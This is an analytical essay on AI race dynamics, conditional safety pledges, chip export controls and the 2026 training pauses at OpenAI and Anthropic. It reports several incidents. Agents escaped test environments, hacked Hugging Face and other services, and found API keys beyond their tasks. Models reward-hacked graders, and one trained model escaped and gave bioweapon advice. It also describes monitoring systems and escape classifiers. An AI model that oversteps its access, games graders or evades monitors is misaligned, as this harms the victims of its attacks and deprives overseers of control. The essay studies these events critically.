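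Copying can therefore make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how far behind the follower starts. A follower that had no hope of winning may become reckless once copying gives it a chance, while one that was already reckless may become more cautious once it draws level. Stafford and colleagues expect both effects in a world where great powers can no longer keep secrets. They add that a side with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly. A developer that expects someone to steal its model within a year might hurry for the same reason.

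*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of a very large disaster doesn't make players wait, and that they rush to deploy as if the danger did not exist. In the simplest case, this can happen because a rival is going to deploy anyway and a second deployment adds nothing to the danger. A developer then faces the same expected loss whether or not it deploys, so only the prize affects its decision. In practice, a second careless developer does add some danger, so the size of the disaster should still have some effect on the decision.

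Other theorists have looked for ways to make losing less painful or racing less attractive. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the Armstrong model to companies that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits they make. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) studies a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, the bargain works only if the follower is moderately far behind.

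All of these models assume a prize worth taking great risks for. The top score on a benchmark index is hardly such a prize, since an AI model usually loses it within weeks. The assumption fits better if one developer automates AI research first and widens its lead over the others, which is the situation Anthropic's policy singles out.

### The pledges of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. When it published a new version in April 2025, the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would do so only if it first confirmed that the danger had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

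The reasoning is that safeguards achieve less once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere without them. If anyone can download a model that writes working exploits, a criminal turned away by OpenAI will use that model instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune at the time that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

The conditions do constrain developers, but they would not stop safety standards from slipping gradually. Suppose an unsafeguarded release creates a 10 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a second developer adds half a percentage point by relaxing its rules. The second developer can fairly call its contribution small, but six developers reasoning this way would together add three points. The promise to stay safer than the rival has a similar weakness, because a company can keep it while lowering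 its standards along with the rival's, as long as its own stay slightly higher.

Google DeepMind's condition was broader because it could apply even if no rival released anything dangerous. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that some measures benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them. It presented those measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

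The argument is stronger for some safety measures than for others. Guarding a model's weights does little good if anyone can download an equally capable model for free. But testing a new model for dangerous behaviour protects a company's staff and customers whatever its competitors do, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to skip it.

### Anthropic's significant lead

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise with commitments that depend on competitors. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which at that time meant models able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

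| | All close rivals can show that catastrophic risk is contained | At least one cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | It delays until it can make a strong case for safety | It delays until it can make a strong case for safety |
| Anthropic has no clear lead | It matches or exceeds its rivals' safety, and delays if necessary | No commitment to delay |

In the top row, the commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The bottom right cell, where the rival is close and careless, is the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. It is the most dangerous of the four cases and the only one without a promise to delay.

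Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which each party does what is sensible for itself and everyone ends up worse off. It argued that if one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

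The argument has some force, since a pause that only changes who is ahead might protect nobody, but it isn't enough to justify Anthropic's position. A careful developer that stops for a month can still study and sell its existing models, and its example may make it easier for others to stop. How much safety research a company loses by being a few months behind is an empirical question, and the policy gives no estimate.

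People close to the subject disagreed about how much had changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the new version, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also blames Anthropic for letting people believe it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied in the comments that the company could have written a conditional promise from the start if it had meant one, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

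The October 2024 version supports both of them. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Someone who read only the main text would have understood the policy as the critic did.

Anthropic has softened the change somewhat. Since April 2026, the policy has stated that the listed commitments don't rule out other pauses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they don't cover. The policy also requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to both approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that it adds little to a risk others already create. The company must also explain how it compared its own models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

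The promise in the top row may rarely apply, because it requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model. According to Mathur, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A company with a few months' lead could hardly be sure that nobody would catch up soon. Anthropic also judges its own lead, and it has a strong commercial reason to conclude that rivals are close behind.

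Since July, a model has counted as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic told investors in November that it might soon meet the second condition, so its commitments about competitors could take effect for the first time.

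The company has so far been more cautious than its written promise requires. In November, it delayed its next large training run by six weeks without claiming a clear lead over its American rivals. Amodei also wants legislation that would require risk assessments and independent testing, and let regulators block models they consider too dangerous. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. A legal requirement would remove much of the reason for conditional pledges, because competitors would have to hold back too.

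### Chip export controls as a way to lengthen the lead

If safety depends on the lead, a government can try to lengthen it by slowing the followers. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Amodei, among the strongest supporters of these controls, argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. In his view, common laws would then govern competition between companies within democracies.

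*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two priorities that follow from the view that a country should race to artificial general intelligence: avoiding rules that slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitors. Amodei accepts the second priority but rejects much of the first. His argument depends on this difference, because slowing rivals doesn't make a country safer if it keeps developing AI as fast as before.

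Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, opposes the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed China to develop its own chips faster. He wants AI developers everywhere, including in China, to build on American technology. When Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Huang has suggested that Amodei considers AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it.

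Each company's position on export controls suits its business. China provided about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. A few months later, when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it loses no customers there because of the controls. They also hold back companies that undercut its prices, and may leave more chips for it to buy. But Nvidia supplies some of Anthropic's chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Two months later Amodei still compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His willingness to criticise a supplier and investor is modest evidence that he believes what he says.

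OpenAI's Sam Altman was more doubtful. He told reporters in August 2025 his instinct was that such controls would not work, because a country can build its own factories or find other workarounds.

Some evidence suggests that limited access to chips holds Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But even if export controls slow China, they don't necessarily make anyone safer. The race model gives three reasons to doubt that they do.

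The rival with the smallest ratio of gap to hostility, Δ/e, limits how safe the leader can be. If an American rival is 0.2 behind with a hostility of 0.25, and a Chinese rival is 0.4 behind with a hostility of 1, the American rival would allow the leader a safety level of 0.8, but the Chinese one limits it to 0.4. Export controls that doubled the Chinese gap would then double the leader's safety. If the American rival's hostility were 0.5 instead, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4 however far the controls set China back. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the case for the controls as a safety measure is much weaker without rules for American companies.

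Controls can also increase hostility. If they lengthened a lead from 0.4 to 0.6 but raised hostility (e) from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.8 to 0.75. China has already threatened countermeasures over American attempts to constrain its AI models.

The third doubt draws on Stafford and colleagues' work on frustrated followers, capable competitors that may become reckless if the gap grows a little but may give up if it grows a lot. Chinese developers are capable, and nobody knows how far behind they would have to fall before they stopped trying.

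### How developers have used their leads

In the model, the leader uses all of any extra lead for safety, because it loses everything in a disaster and gains nothing by finishing early. A real company would bear only part of the damage, and it has bills to pay and customers to win even when no competitor is near. The record of earlier leads is therefore a better guide than the formula to how much safety a longer lead would add.

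OpenAI had the longest lead of recent years. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it, even though no one else had anything comparable. While GPT-4 was still the leading model, OpenAI also promised compute to its Superalignment team, a promise it reportedly didn't keep. Keeping it would not have been easier in any later period, at least as far as competition was concerned.

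Anthropic's early history is more encouraging. The company trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began selling Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. By then ChatGPT had taken the market that Anthropic might have opened. This is a clear case of a developer giving up a commercial advantage to avoid speeding up the race, though Anthropic was then a small company with no public shareholders and no compute contracts lasting into the 2040s.

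States have not always slowed down when a rival fell away. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, and Emery-Xu and colleagues recall Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. Yet the project did not pause when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its weapon that July, though the ongoing war with Japan gave the scientists another reason to continue.

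Supporters of export controls could answer these examples by saying in advance how much of a lead they would give up. A delay as long as Anthropic's six-week one in November 2026 would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead Amodei estimates over China. But Anthropic's policy gives no such proportion. It also doesn't define a "significant" lead in months, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise or had decided the lead was gone.

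## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026, although they were competing closely. Most of the pauses followed incidents with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. During tests and training, agents had entered systems they had no permission to use.

| Company | What prompted the pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
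|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Customer products and some research |
| OpenAI | The same attack, and Astra's hacking ability | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Less risky training |
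| OpenAI | A research model's escape to the internet in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests with agents |
| Anthropic | No incident | The main training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks from November | Smaller research projects |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research computers. When OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, it shut down the service that ran its training tasks in separate containers, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports.

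OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from doing any research work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company considers such training especially risky because it can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

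OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. If that hold also began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. It was partly due to GPT-6 Astra, which had no role in the attack but which OpenAI thought might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI told the White House in early August that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

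Astra still went on sale six days after the large run restarted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes clear that the larger runs the company had held back were for future versions of the model. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman said in August that new models were coming soon and that the pause would affect more distant releases. The pause therefore delayed OpenAI's later products more than the one it was about to sell.

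The safeguards OpenAI added may cost it more than the pause. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the training or evaluation.

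OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a day on compute, and $20 million of that is inference it has to monitor. The monitoring would cost about $1.5 billion a year. If the same developer stopped training for two weeks, $560 million of chip time would go unused.

### What Anthropic stopped, and when

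OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left an internet connection open. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test. All the models were running without their cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do.

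Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the conditions for resuming. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, and it asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and tell the model exactly what it may access. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but some risky environments remained paused until a person could review them.

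Anthropic took its most disruptive measures before the July break-ins. In an effort that began in early April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work by early summer.

Anthropic had also interrupted training earlier in the year. In February, it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to satisfy its graders instead of doing the task. In April, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and restored those only after repairing them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

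To test what might have happened without such repairs, Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved to that degree. Another AI model made up the result of every action in these simulations, so they are weaker evidence of what the trained model would do on real computers.

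Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the freeze. Customers who ask for working software don't want a model that has learned to fake passing tests, so repairing the training environments protects the product and lowers the risk of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### The September escape

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet despite OpenAI's new safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. According to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, it emerged shortly before the pause became public that agents collecting data from US government websites had gone beyond their tasks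 and found software developers' API keys on the Education Department's site.

OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded, finding unknown flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

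Outsiders benefited from some of this work. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the problem, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI said that in its own systems it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take more skill to exploit, and each new model is likely to be more skilled than the last. OpenAI also didn't publish a threshold that its systems had to meet before training could restart, so outsiders can't tell whether it waited long enough.

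The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month but released GPT-6.1 Sol. It announced the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, so customers did not wait long for a better Astra.

### Why the companies stopped

OpenAI had strong reasons to keep training. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu reports that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and that some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed.

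By 20 July OpenAI no longer controlled the machines it used for research. An agent that can move freely through a developer's network might reach the model weights or spoil experiments, so any company would want to repair the network before continuing valuable work on it. Commercial interest alone is therefore enough to explain the first emergency shutdown. It explains the weeks of extra alignment tests less well, since a company can secure its network without making its models better behaved.

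Legal exposure was another reason to pause. American hacking law mostly punishes intentional access, so a company whose agents act unexpectedly has some defence. That defence weakens if the company keeps running the same agents in the same way after learning what they did. Victims can also sue for negligence, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Investigations by the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) and in the Senate may have added to the pressure, but they became public only in September, after the July pause.

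Customers mattered too, because developers increasingly sell agents that work inside a business's own systems, and few businesses will accept an agent that might attack them. OpenAI advertised Astra partly on this point. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the September escape and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a perfect score guarantees little about later models.

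Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A scandal that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would have cost it more than $800 million, so some caution in August made financial sense. The February rollback and the April freeze are harder to explain this way, because both came before the July incidents and Anthropic did not describe them publicly until 31 August.

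Employees also pressed for caution. In July, about 1,337 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes an AI newsletter. They did not ask their employers to stop alone. The signatories included senior managers, so the statement was partly a message from the companies' leaders to the government.

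Researchers can also leave over safety, in which case the developer loses their knowledge and a competitor may hire them. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers in the weeks before Altman discussed a possible joint pause with his staff.

Some online commenters suspected that the August pause was marketing, or that a developer could blame safety for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily distinguish either from a real safety pause. OpenAI did disclose an attack by its own agents and admit that they had got into its research systems. That could hurt its reputation, which makes marketing a less likely motive. But nobody outside the company has confirmed which runs stopped, or for how long.

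Companies paused training for different reasons. OpenAI probably acted in July and September mainly out of fear of further break-ins and lawsuits. Concern about the danger itself is a more plausible motive where a company acted without a public incident, as Anthropic did in February, April and November, although Anthropic also stood to gain a better product and more secure weights.

### Whether competitors gained

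OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively but doesn't say by how much. Nobody appears to have published evidence that customers switched suppliers because of it, and sales figures suggest that few did. Anthropic's growth slowed in the quarter that included nearly all of OpenAI's two pauses. OpenAI also had other uses for idle training chips when it paused again. Eight days after launching Astra, it was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

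Anthropic was also slowing some of its work in August, which limited how much either company could gain on the other. Any loss of capability would appear later than a loss of sales. If the large training run that OpenAI postponed produces a model in 2027, the delay may matter then, but outsiders would have to guess when the model would otherwise have been ready.

These pauses therefore provide little evidence that a developer that stops for a few weeks will fall hopelessly behind. They are less informative about a pause of six months or a year, which would outlast most leads over competitors.

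### Amodei's call for a joint slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were becoming better at building their successors, which could speed up progress beyond what people can understand or control, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly agents could behave.

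Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises Amodei's plan. Each developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked AI development. Finally, democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where possible, though he acknowledged it would be difficult to verify whether they kept their promises.

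Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, the part of the plan that a company can do alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

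Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face or the September escape, because both happened during the developer's own testing and training. But it would let a company keep its strongest model for its own research.

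President Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Their opposition matters because a few companies can't slow the frontier if another well-funded one refuses, and because an agreement between competitors to delay their products could break US antitrust law. Anthropic had asked in August for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism", but the companies probably couldn't get one without the government's help.

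### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. The suspicion has an economic basis, because the leading developers could all profit from slowing down together, while one that slows down alone loses money. The developer in the earlier example needed $143 million a week to recover its costs during a seven-week lead. If everyone agreed to release models a third less often, the lead would last ten and a half weeks and the developer would need only $95 million a week.

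The effect on smaller rivals depends on the rules. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for audits, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual sales at its third-quarter pace, but 10 per cent for a newcomer with annual sales of $500 million. A fixed fee would therefore favour the leaders. Rules that apply only above a high level of capability would largely avoid this.

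A limit on capability could have the opposite effect. If the leaders had to stop at a certain level for six months while a rival four months behind continued up to the same level, the rival would catch up. Leaders with compute bills that run for decades would have good commercial reasons to dislike that. Accepting a limit on their best models is therefore better evidence that they care about safety than proposing a licence they can easily afford.

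### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation, saying that only a law could ensure wide compliance. One principle would require developers to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly. These duties fit the events of 2026 better than rules on release would.

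A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, which developers could relax as safety methods improved. They argued that even a well-behaved system could escape human control if it became far too capable for people to understand. Under common standards, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed a set level of capability, and careful companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. InfoCom reports that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

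OpenAI wants to base the levels on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens y_1 to y_N, it is

exp( −(1/N) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8. Lower values mean better prediction.

Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total probability of one in 2⁴⁰. If the first divides the passage into ten tokens and the second into twenty, their perplexities are 16 and 4. Regulators would have to correct for this and use the same text for every company.

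OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness, because a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model better at hacking without changing its perplexity much. OpenAI paused this kind of training in August. The other tests would have to detect much of the improvement that perplexity misses.

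In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. He said that Anthropic now required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached, and that no incident had caused the delay. UA.News reports that the company has moved sensitive training to isolated computer clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the pause if security isn't good enough by January.

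Amodei announced the pause 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors had already read in the prospectus about a training delay of more than a month, so the timing is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. The pause was the only large one still in force in early December, and Anthropic alone will decide whether the condition for ending it has been met.

### The promised outside evaluators

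Anthropic began to keep its promise in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

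Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Withholding the design protects a trade secret, but it could make it harder to check whether a future model still reasons in readable text.

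OpenAI had tested a stricter arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that works on AI safety, each sent one researcher. The researchers had an escort on site and could not take the company's devices off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

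On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that asks companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

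CNA reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. They also worry that an evaluator might take information to a rival. Confidentiality agreements and company-owned computers can address much of that risk. A right to remove embarrassing findings would not protect a company's methods, and it would make the evaluators much less useful to everyone else.
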